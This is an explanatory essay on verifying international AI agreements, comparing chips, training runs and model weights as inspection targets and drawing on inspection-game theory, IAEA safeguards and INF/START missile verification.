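# Persistent stocks and transient events as targets of AI treaty verification

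## What an AI agreement could restrict: objects, activities and files

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to it, and arms control depends on it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, traces the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 partly to new ways of verifying missiles, which let Washington and Moscow consider more kinds of deals. Since about 2023 a small group of researchers has asked how governments could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the answer depends on what the agreement restricts. Chips and data centres last for years, and an inspector can count them. A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, ends, and an inspector who arrives afterwards finds only the traces it left. The finished model is a file, which its owner can copy without anyone noticing.

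### From chips to model weights

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI efficiently; the usual example is Nvidia's H100. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a chip sits with its memory on a circuit board, several boards go into a server, and racks of linked servers make up a cluster. A data centre houses one or more clusters and their supporting equipment. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Since chips differ in speed, writers on the subject often convert them into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 H100s, so an agreement has to state which chips count.

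In a training run, a developer passes data through a model on a cluster and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 1,000 of them working at half that rate would complete a run of that size in about seven weeks.

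The training run leaves behind the model weights, which in a large model are hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers. The weights and the code to run them make up a working model. To use the model, its operator loads the weights onto chips again and feeds in users' requests, a step called inference.

### Stocks, events and copyable files

Three questions sort these things for an inspector. How long does the thing exist? Can anyone count it? Can its holder duplicate it unseen?

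A **stock** is a set of physical objects that last for years and that an inspector can count. An **event** is an activity with a beginning and an end, such as a training run or a nuclear test. A **copyable file** is information that its holder can duplicate with almost no effort or expense while the original stays in place.

| Possible target | How long does it exist? | Can an inspector count it? | Can someone duplicate it unseen? | Kind |
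|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Years | Yes, one by one | No; new ones come from very few factories | Stock |
| Data centre buildings | Years | Yes, the large ones most easily | Hard for a large site, easier for a small one | Stock |
| Training runs | Often months at the frontier | Only during the run, or from records | A repeat takes as much chip time as the original | Event |
| Large-scale use of a finished model | As long as the operator keeps it going | Only as chip time or logged requests | Doubling the use takes about twice the chip time | Event |
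| Model weights | Until every holder deletes them | No; an unknown copy leaves no gap in the count | Yes | Copyable file |
| Algorithms | Indefinitely, on paper, on disk and in people's memory | No | Yes, and others may rediscover them | Copyable file |

For an inspector, large-scale use of an AI system is more like a repeated event than a persistent stock, even though a chatbot may run for years. The chips and weights persist, but the use itself consists of many short computations, and nobody can examine a computation after it finishes unless someone kept a record.

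Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because production depends on so few companies. They count one maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips (ASML), three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and one company, TSMC, that fabricates almost all advanced logic. If less advanced chips became enough for a violation, secret factories would become feasible, although they think such a factory would still be easier to find than a hidden data centre of the size that would then matter.

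The first of the three questions is the most directly relevant to inspection because its answer determines the period in which inspectors could find a violation or evidence of one.

### Accurate declarations and complete ones

The literature takes two terms from computer security. The **prover** is the party that must show it complies, and the **verifier** is the party that checks. A prover can be a company or a government. In a treaty between rivals, each state may have to be both prover and verifier.

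Verification normally starts from a **declaration**, the prover's own report of what it holds or does. Baker and colleagues want declarations of who owns large clusters and of what the clusters are used for. Declarations of use are far more sensitive because they would include weights, data and training code, and Baker and colleagues want them examined only through technology that reveals nothing but the verdict. Ownership lists reveal less, though an adversary could use them to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

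A state's declaration can be inaccurate or incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checks for both faults, and Baker and colleagues based their own scheme on its practice. Suppose a state declares forty data centres holding 900,000 chips. Inspectors can check the declaration's accuracy by visiting those sites and counting the chips, but to check its completeness they must search for undeclared data centres without knowing where to look.

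For computing, the scheme has four subgoals. The verifier has to establish that:

- **1.A:** the prover really did the work it declared, as it described it;
- **1.B:** the declared work, taken as true, obeys the rules;
- **2.A:** the known clusters did no large-scale work beyond what the prover declared;
- **2.B:** no large clusters exist that the prover failed to declare.

If all four hold, it follows that no large-scale use of AI chips broke the rules. Real checks miss things, though, and a prover set on cheating will go for the check it is most likely to survive. So the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check:

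P(detection) ≈ min(p₁.A, p₁.B, p₂.A, p₂.B)

If, to use invented figures, three of the checks each have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation and the fourth has a 30 per cent chance, the verifier has about a 30 per cent chance of catching a well-chosen violation. Spending more on the three good checks does not raise that chance. The formula does not cover a prover who splits the violation, doing part of it in unreported hours at a known site and part at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for that case, such as setting each check's threshold at half the level used in the overall rule.

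Not every rule needs all four. To check a cap on how much computing power a party may own, the verifier can ask for ownership declarations and then work on 2.B alone, because what the chips are doing doesn't matter. To check a ban on some kinds of training, the verifier has to find out what the chips did, which also requires the other three. This difference is the practical reason for separating stocks from events, and Harack and colleagues' estimates of what states could verify reflect it. They judge that rules on the computations inside data centres are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort.

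### Why most proposals start from chips

An agreement could in principle track something other than chips. Baker and colleagues compare six resources used in AI by their specialization and physical footprint. The more exclusively a resource serves large-scale AI, the less a verifier tracking it needs to pry into unrelated business. Bulkier resources are also harder to hide.

| Resource | Specialized to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
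|---|---|---|
| Compute (high-end AI chips) | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only chips do well in both columns. Of the other resources, electricity comes closest. Large AI data centres draw unusually dense power and often have their own substations, but an operator can spread the load over many sites, and tracing a power plant's output to all its uses may be difficult. Water fails because some data centres use chillers and need hardly any. The entries are judgements supported by short notes, and a few are debatable, but probably no reasonable change would put another resource ahead of chips.

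The comparison omits model weights because it covers the inputs to AI, and weights are an output. By the same two tests, weights would be similar to algorithms because they are specialized and tiny.

Other authors also start with chips, but for different reasons. Harack and colleagues stress that chips are physical and that AI-specialized hardware far outperforms ordinary hardware, so chips should remain necessary even if methods change. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain is narrow, while developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

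A chip-based rule weakens over time because better algorithms get more capability from the same hardware, and factories keep making more and faster chips. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computing power will hold back a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI while others prepare defences.

### Limits in force and limits on paper

As far as public reporting shows, no binding international agreement limits AI development. In September 2026 the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It is to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, and the two sides have also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. President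 Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes the dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow development.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise concerns how AI is used, and compliance is especially hard to check in this field. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after five years of work.

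Researchers have proposed going much further. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which name a size above which training runs would be banned. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, which DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they prefer to err on the low side.

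The two proposals with the highest ceilings, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, also cap computing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second respectively. A speed cap applies to the hardware, which will still be there at the next inspection, whereas a cap on total FLOP applies to a training run, which is an event. At the 8-bit rate used above, 10¹⁹ FLOP per second is about 5,000 H100s.

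Scher and colleagues' draft treaty covers all three kinds of target. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities. It also restricts research into better algorithms. There is nothing to count in such research, so the treaty relies on measures such as interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

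## How long a violation can be detected

A violation that lasts gives inspectors several chances to find it. Suppose a state hides a data centre for several years, and inspectors who search once a year have a chance q of finding it on each visit. They miss it on all of n visits with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

P(found within n visits) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each visit has a 30 per cent chance of finding a stock (q = 0.3), the chance of having found it is 51 per cent after two visits, 66 per cent after three and above 90 per cent after seven. A mediocre search can therefore be good enough for a stock, provided that the inspectors keep coming back and a late discovery is still useful.

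The formula holds only if the chance of detection on each visit is independent of earlier visits. Suppose instead that the inspectors' methods cannot work in half of all hiding places, and that q = 0.6 in the other half. The chance of detection on the first visit is still 30 per cent, but it rises to only 47 per cent over three visits and cannot exceed 50 per cent however many visits are made. Inspectors can recover some of the loss by changing their methods from year to year.

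### The duration of a training run

A training run may be over before the first annual visit. Its duration is the total computation divided by the speed at which the cluster works:

T = H / (N · a · u)

H is the run's total FLOP, N the number of chips, a each chip's peak FLOP per second, and u the utilization, or the fraction of that peak the cluster achieves in practice. At 40 per cent utilization, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (about the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers), does 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on this cluster takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

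An inspector who visits once, on a random day of the year, has about an 8 per cent chance (29 in 365) of arriving during the run. The chance of detecting the violation is the same if inspectors always recognize prohibited training when they are present, but falls below 6 per cent if three in ten would miss it. If inspectors always recognize it, 12 visits on independently chosen days raise the chance of detection to 63 per cent, and 28 visits raise it to 90 per cent.

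Doubling the number of chips halves the time a run takes, so the size of the cluster matters as much as the size of the run. The same 100,000 chips would take about seven hours to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. So the lower an agreement sets its limit, the less time inspectors have to catch a large operator exceeding it.

### Fixed dates and random dates

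The 8 per cent figure holds only if the developer doesn't know the inspection date. If inspectors always come in the first week of March, the developer can train at any other time of year, and the chance of detection falls to zero.

Game theorists have studied this contest since the early 1960s, when Dresher published a model that he thought might help to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In an inspection game, an inspector with a limited number of visits faces an opponent who knows that number and chooses when to break the rules. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sorts these games by the inspector's aim. In "playing for time" games, the violation continues until an inspection finds it, and the inspector wants to find it as early as possible. In "critical time" games, a detection counts only if it comes within a set period. A hidden data centre is a violation of the first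 type, and a training run that leaves no traces is one of the second.

Suppose a violator wants to go undetected for as long as possible, and inspectors visit once during the year and do a thorough check at the end that finds any violation. If the visit always comes at mid-year, the violator can start on 1 January or just after the inspectors leave, and either way gets half a year. Any other fixed date leaves a longer gap on one side. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002), which uses a polluting factory as its example, shows that both sides have to randomize their dates, because a violator who knew the inspection date would do best to start just after it, and an inspector who knew the starting date would do best to visit just after that.

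Diamond worked out how in 1982. Let the year run from 0 to 1. The inspector should draw the date of the visit from a distribution with density

f(t) = 1/(1 − t), for t between 0 and 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

This density makes the violator indifferent about when to start. A violator who waits for a short time dt loses dt of undetected activity. But with probability f(t)dt the visit falls within the wait, and the violator then gains 1 − t, because it is safe until the end of the year. The loss and gain cancel when f(t)(1 − t) = 1, which gives the density above. The probabilities add up to 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, so the visit never comes later than about 19 August. The expected time to detection is 1/e of the year, or 134 days, compared with 183 days for the fixed mid-year visit.

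| Visits during the year | Expected days to detection, evenly spaced visits | Expected days to detection, random visits that the violator cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 134 |
| 2 | 122 | 78 |
| 3 | 91 | 55 |
| 12 | 28 | 15 |

For k visits, the evenly spaced schedule gives 1/(k + 1) of a year, and the random one approaches 1/(2k + 2/3). With many visits, randomizing their timing helps almost as much as doubling their number.

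This gain depends entirely on keeping inspections secret. A violator who can see each visit will start as soon as the inspectors have left, and Avenhaus and Krieger show that evenly spaced visits are then the inspector's best plan. Inspectors at a data centre are hard to overlook, so the random column is more realistic for instruments and remote surveillance.

Inspectors' mistakes also reduce the gain. Rothenstein and Zamir add a probability β that the visit misses a violation already under way. Without false alarms, the expected detection time in their solution is e^−(1 − β) of a year. If β is 0.3, that is 181 days, about what a perfect inspector would achieve on a fixed date. The best fixed date at the same miss rate gives 215 days. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent adds less than a day, because false alarms hurt the inspector in this model only by revealing that the year's one visit is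 over.

Random timing helps more against a training run than against a persistent stock, because a visit after the run has ended finds nothing. If inspectors come exactly every 30 days, a developer can start a 29-day run just after one visit and finish before the next. Suppose instead that each day carries a 1-in-30 chance of a visit, regardless of when the last one was. Inspectors make as many visits on average, but the chance of at least one during the run is 1 − (29/30)²⁹, or 63 per cent. The developer cannot improve its odds by tracking past visits, because a visit yesterday does not make one tomorrow any less likely.

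Whether 63 per cent is enough depends on the stakes. By the definition in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a party if it can expect to gain less from violating than from complying. Suppose that compliance gains it nothing, an undetected violation gains it d, and a detected one costs it b. With detection probability p, the party is better off complying if

b/d > (1 − p)/p

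If the chance of detection is 8 per cent, the loss from being caught must be more than eleven times the gain from success to deter a violation, compared with about 0.6 times the gain if the chance is 63 per cent. There may be no penalty large enough to meet the higher threshold for a government that expects a decisive advantage from a prohibited model.

### While it happens, while traces last, before it pays

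So far the inspector has had to arrive during the run. In practice inspectors can also find a violation from what it leaves behind, and other governments care whether they learn of it in time to act. That makes three periods to keep apart:

- the time during which the act goes on;
- the time during which traces of it survive;
- the time before the violator gains the benefit.

The first two together make up the detection window. The benefit sets a separate deadline. If traces survive until time t₁, the benefit arrives at time t₂, and other parties need a time r to respond, all counted from the start of the violation, then timely detection has to come before

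min(t₁, t₂ − r)

Suppose the developer in the 29-day example can start using its model 60 days after training ends, and other governments need 30 days to agree on a response and carry it out. Inspectors then have to detect the violation by day 59 to prevent the developer from benefiting. If the run leaves no traces, they can detect it only during the 29 days of training. If logs survive for a year after the run, inspectors can prove the violation until day 394, and a visit every twelve months will always fall within that period. But the logs don't extend the day-59 deadline, and a yearly visit on a random day has only a 16 per cent chance of meeting it.

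Stocks have such deadlines too. A secret data centre may stand for ten years, but if it can finish a prohibited run within six months of opening, most annual visits will come too late. There is a 50 per cent chance that a visit falls within those six months, so with q = 0.3 the chance of discovering the data centre in time is 15 per cent, compared with 66 per cent over three visits.

### How nuclear inspectors set their intervals

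The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to use this kind of reasoning to set a timetable for its inspections, known as safeguards. Their objective under the model agreement is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and the deterrence of diversion by the risk of early detection. To plan inspections, the agency had to define both quoted phrases in numbers.

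The current IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) defines a **significant quantity** as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. **Conversion time** is the time it takes to turn a given form of that material into the metal components of a bomb. The estimates of conversion time are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built all the plants it needs, tested the processes with substitute materials, and finished and tested the non-nuclear parts. They exclude the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the weapon.

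The last column below gives the timeliness goals, the agency's target times for detecting a diversion. The figures come from an earlier edition of the glossary, as quoted in Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). The 2022 edition still links inspection frequency to such goals, but its definitions of detection time and the inspection goal contain no figures for them.

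| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time (2022) | Timeliness goal (earlier edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235; 8 kg uranium-233 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated oxides, other compounds, mixtures or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
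| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 and uranium-233; thorium | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium); 20 tonnes thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The more work a material still needs before it can be used in a weapon, the longer inspectors can wait between visits. Under the criteria behind these goals, the IAEA prepares for two kinds of diversion. The frequent visits are meant to catch a state that takes a significant quantity all at once. To catch a state that removes a little at a time, inspectors compare the plant's books with a full physical inventory at the end of an accounting period, typically a year.

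The IAEA also makes surprise inspections, within limits. For routine inspections it normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, but it may make some visits without notice. At fuel fabrication plants it can combine short notice with random dates. The operator sends its operating data to a secure electronic mailbox almost as events happen, and inspectors later compare the data with what they find at the plant. Because the data are already in the mailbox, the operator cannot adjust them after learning of a visit.

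The agency can't simply inspect more often, because its agreements require it to keep the number of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with doing its job. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) describes the model agreement as a balance between sparing states unnecessary burdens and letting the agency reach sound, independent conclusions.

### A month's interval for a ten-day job

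According to the table, a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but the goal allowed a month for detecting the diversion. A state that took the metal just after a monthly visit would finish the components about three weeks before the next one.

Cochran finds the seven to ten days reasonable because, by his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He concludes that the one-month goal is too long and that the goals should match the lower end of each conversion time. Even with those shorter goals, he argues, the warning would come too late for diplomacy, because the agency's staff could hardly write their report to its governing board in a week. He proposes barring states without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity of such material. He adds that limited resources and resistance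 from member states kept inspections less frequent than even the existing goals required.

In the agency's defence, the expert group that proposed the numbers in 1977 called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements, and Cochran himself reports that the IAEA accepted them on those terms. Inspections can also deter a violation without being certain to detect it. If there is a 1-in-30 chance of an inspection each day, a state that needs ten days has a 29 per cent chance of being inspected before it finishes.

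A more substantial reply is that the table's conversion times assume secret conversion plants already exist. If the agency has good reason to believe that a state has none, it can expect conversion to take longer, because the state would have nowhere to process diverted material. For this reason, the IAEA relaxes inspections in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, an approach called integrated safeguards. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that this approach requires high confidence that inspectors would find every secret plant in the country and that the state could not send the material to another country for processing. The agency's argument seems most convincing for spent fuel, which a state has to reprocess before it can use the plutonium. It is weakest for metal, which needs only casting and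 machining.

More frequent checks would run into a technical limit at plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder, where inspectors have to measure the material because they cannot count it. Kuperman and colleagues consider a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent. A loss would have to reach 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it while keeping false alarms at 5 per cent. In the standard calculation behind such a figure, an alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero keeps false alarms at 5 per cent, and a real loss has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold to trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time. The loss must therefore equal 3.29 standard deviations, each about 75 kg in this case. Weekly inventories would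 make sudden losses easier to detect, but a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week.

Specialists have never agreed on how much timeliness matters. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) already recorded disagreement about what timely detection meant, how much of it the IAEA needed, and whether to prioritize detecting diversions sooner or detecting smaller ones.

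### A conversion time for AI

For AI, the nearest equivalent of conversion time is the time from when a party starts to misuse something it holds to when it has a usable prohibited model. (Breakout time, which matters for limits on chips, is a related measure.) If the IAEA's pessimistic assumptions also apply to AI, the developer has already prepared its data and code and tested them in smaller, permitted runs. Most of the remaining work is computing, so the formula for T gives an estimate of this time.

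As with nuclear material, the answer depends on the starting point. No official table exists, but the 29-day example suggests how one might look:

| What the party already holds | What it still has to do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights of a prohibited model | Load them onto chips | Hours |
| A permitted model with half the prohibited amount of training | Do the other half | 14 days |
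| A working cluster of 100,000 chips | Do the whole run | 29 days |
| The same chips without a data centre | Build or adapt one, then do the run | Months or longer, plus 29 days |

A half-trained model closely resembles enriched reactor fuel. Cochran calculates that starting from fuel enriched to 4 per cent instead of natural uranium, and accepting more waste, cuts the enrichment work for one significant quantity by more than 80 per cent. A limit that permits training up to just below the threshold would leave developers with the equivalent of that fuel.

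A significant quantity for AI would be the number of chips that could complete a prohibited run within a chosen time. Rearranging the formula gives N = H/(T · a · u). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP completed in one year would need about 7,900 chips like those in the example.

The comparison has weaknesses. The IAEA's conversion times depend on metallurgy and chemistry, and the 2022 glossary still gives the seven to ten days that Cochran discussed in 2005. A table for AI would go out of date quickly. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, the 29 days would shrink to about seven in two years, even without new chips. It is also harder to tell when a violator starts to benefit. A bomb is useless until it is complete, but developers usually save intermediate weights during training, and a model that is nine-tenths trained may already do most of what the finished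 one would. The deadline for timely detection could therefore fall before the run ends. A FLOP limit also lacks a physical basis like the one that roughly determines how much plutonium a bomb needs.

If an AI inspectorate followed Cochran's advice and matched its inspection intervals to the shortest conversion time, it would have to visit the 100,000-chip cluster at least every two weeks to guard against the half-trained model. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same cluster reaches in seven hours, it would have to visit several times a day. The IAEA's rules address a comparable problem at plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium by allowing continuous inspection. According to the IAEA, this means that inspectors witness the key operations and record measurements and operating data so that they always know where the material is, but they do not necessarily have to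 be in the building all the time.

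## How arms-control treaties verified by counting weapons

A missile may stay at the same base for years, whereas nuclear material in a working plant changes form every day, so the treaties that limited missiles could rely largely on counts at intervals. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the United States had proposed on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, but few agreements provided for them until the late 1980s. Until then, the two countries mostly watched each other's weapons by satellite. In 1987, the 35 signatories of the Stockholm Document, an agreement on military exercises, carried out five inspections between them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December, entitled the two countries to more than 340 inspections in its first year.

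The INF Treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, and New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, put ceilings on long-range weapons instead. All three treaties kept what was in effect a stock account:

S₁ = S₀ + A − R

S₀ is the stock at the first count, A is the number of weapons added since then, R is the number removed, and S₁ is the number that should exist now. Each part of the inspection system supplied or checked one of these figures.

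### The first count

Each side listed its INF missiles, launchers and support equipment, with their locations, in a memorandum attached to the treaty. Inspectors had 60 days from 1 July 1988, a month after the treaty came into force, to check these lists against what they found. The Federation of American Scientists reports that American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams made 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Together they recorded 7,681 items.

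Inspectors needed reliable dimensions to recognize a missile. One American team went to six Soviet sites and measured one missile, one launcher and one piece of equipment picked at random from each missile group. Later American teams used these figures as their standard. A Soviet team measured American missiles for the same purpose.

Inspectors can identify a missile's type from its dimensions, but they cannot tell it from others of the same type. An inspector who sees 30 missiles at one base in April and 30 at another in June cannot tell whether there are 60 missiles or the same 30 have moved. START required a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, on mobile missiles, and New START extended the practice to all delivery systems (Glaser 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*). An inspector who finds a missile with an unlisted number has evidence of a violation without counting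 the rest.

Under New START, the parties shared a database of their weapons' locations, numbers and technical characteristics (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2018). They exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Without the notifications, inspectors who found three launchers missing from a base would not have known whether this was a violation or an ordinary transfer.

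### Visits at short notice

After the first count, each side could check a sample of the other's declared INF sites every year. According to a Soviet general who ran his country's inspections, the team landed at an agreed airport and had up to 24 hours to name the site it wanted to see. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, which left little time to clear a base of large missiles and their launchers. The inspection could last another 24 hours.

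The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections* gives each side's quota as 20 such visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total. According to the federation's tally, each side had made 105 of these inspections by June 1994, all that the quotas allowed up to then.

How much could 20 visits achieve when the Soviet Union had declared 130 sites? If inspectors choose k of N sites at random, and m sites hold something prohibited, the chance of visiting at least one of those m is

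P = 1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With N = 130 and k = 20, a violation at a single site has a 15 per cent chance of a visit within the year. If the violation extends to ten sites, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large violation than a small one, which suits arms control, since a few extra missiles seldom alter the military balance. But the sample came only from declared sites, so missiles hidden anywhere else were outside the calculation.

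| | INF Treaty | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limited | Ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range, to zero | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | Long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, and deployed warheads |
| Types of inspection | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Short-notice visits per side per year | 20, then 15, then 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Permanent monitoring at factories | Yes | Yes | No |

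New START allowed 18 inspections a year: ten at bases with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (Type Two). START allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that the drop was smaller than it looks, because each Type One inspection covered what had taken two inspections under START. There were also fewer sites to inspect, with 35 in Russia compared with 70 in four former Soviet states under START. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites Admiral Mullen's remark that New START allowed almost twice as many inspections per facility as START. That is right if each Type One inspection counts as two, which gives 0.8 inspections per site a year, compared with 0.4 under START. If each counts as one, the New START figure is 0.51.

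### Destroying missiles and closing sites

Removals were the easiest part of the weapons count to verify, because a party that has promised to destroy missiles wants credit for doing so and has good reason to invite inspectors and wait for them. Over three years the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 INF missiles and the United States 846. Crews exploded the unarmed missiles and burned their stages, or cut them in half and severed the wings and tails, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Inspectors from both countries signed a report when the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991.

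To close a missile base, the owner gave 30 days' notice, removed all the missiles and their equipment, demolished supporting structures such as launch pads, and stopped all related activity, including training and repair. The other side then had 60 days to inspect the site. The owner could use the land for something else, but the site remained open to short-notice visits, so moving missiles back in would have risked detection.

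All this produced a great many inspections. Glaser puts the total at about 850 for the INF Treaty and more than 1,100 for START.

### Thirteen years at the factory gate

New production was harder to verify. A party has no reason to draw attention to missiles it should not be building, and a factory can add to the stock between inspections. The INF Treaty banned production, which would have made A zero, but one Soviet factory could legitimately continue making something very similar.

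The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, a banned two-stage missile, and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted three-stage intercontinental missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had physically similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, a difference nobody could see from outside a sealed canister.

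Both missiles were also mobile, and Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) describes them as "by design, very hard to find" once they had left the factory. Inspectors visiting the plant once a month would have seen only the missiles inside that day. A missile is a stock, but its departure from the factory is an event that lasts a few minutes and is the best opportunity to count it.

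The negotiators therefore agreed that up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant, monitor its gates and patrol its perimeter around the clock for up to 13 years, though they could not go inside. The inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big enough for an INF missile, and use an imaging device to find the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile and look into the open canister. Imaging every large railcar made up for the small number of these checks, which alone would have been a modest deterrent. If the plant had shipped a hypothetical 40 missiles in a year, a single disguised SS-20 would have had a 20 per cent chance of being among the eight.

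The first 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors began work in Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. No American factory posed the verification problem that Votkinsk did, but the United States accepted the Soviet inspectors for the sake of reciprocity. Most of the Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, whose staff of 23 included engineers, linguists and chefs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A nurse who worked there from 1991 recalled 12-hour shifts in a small metal building and a living area of about two and a half acres, which the inspectors could leave only with permission and an escort.

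The most serious dispute, recounted by the Federation of American Scientists, was over the X-ray machine, CargoScan. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Americans asked to scan it. Soviet officials had raised objections about magnetic tape storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety, and did not accept that the machine was ready for use. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound, under constant observation. On 9 March the Soviet side announced that it was taking the railcar out unscanned. The American commander ordered photographs and demanded that the canister be opened, and the Soviet officials agreed. Two more missiles left the same day after manual checks but no scan. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and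 by the end of the month the machine was scanning railcars.

For more than a week, constant observation preserved what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered an item. The episode also shows that much of the work of a permanent presence is procedural. The treaty already gave inspectors the right to take images, but it took high-level diplomacy to settle how they would use it.

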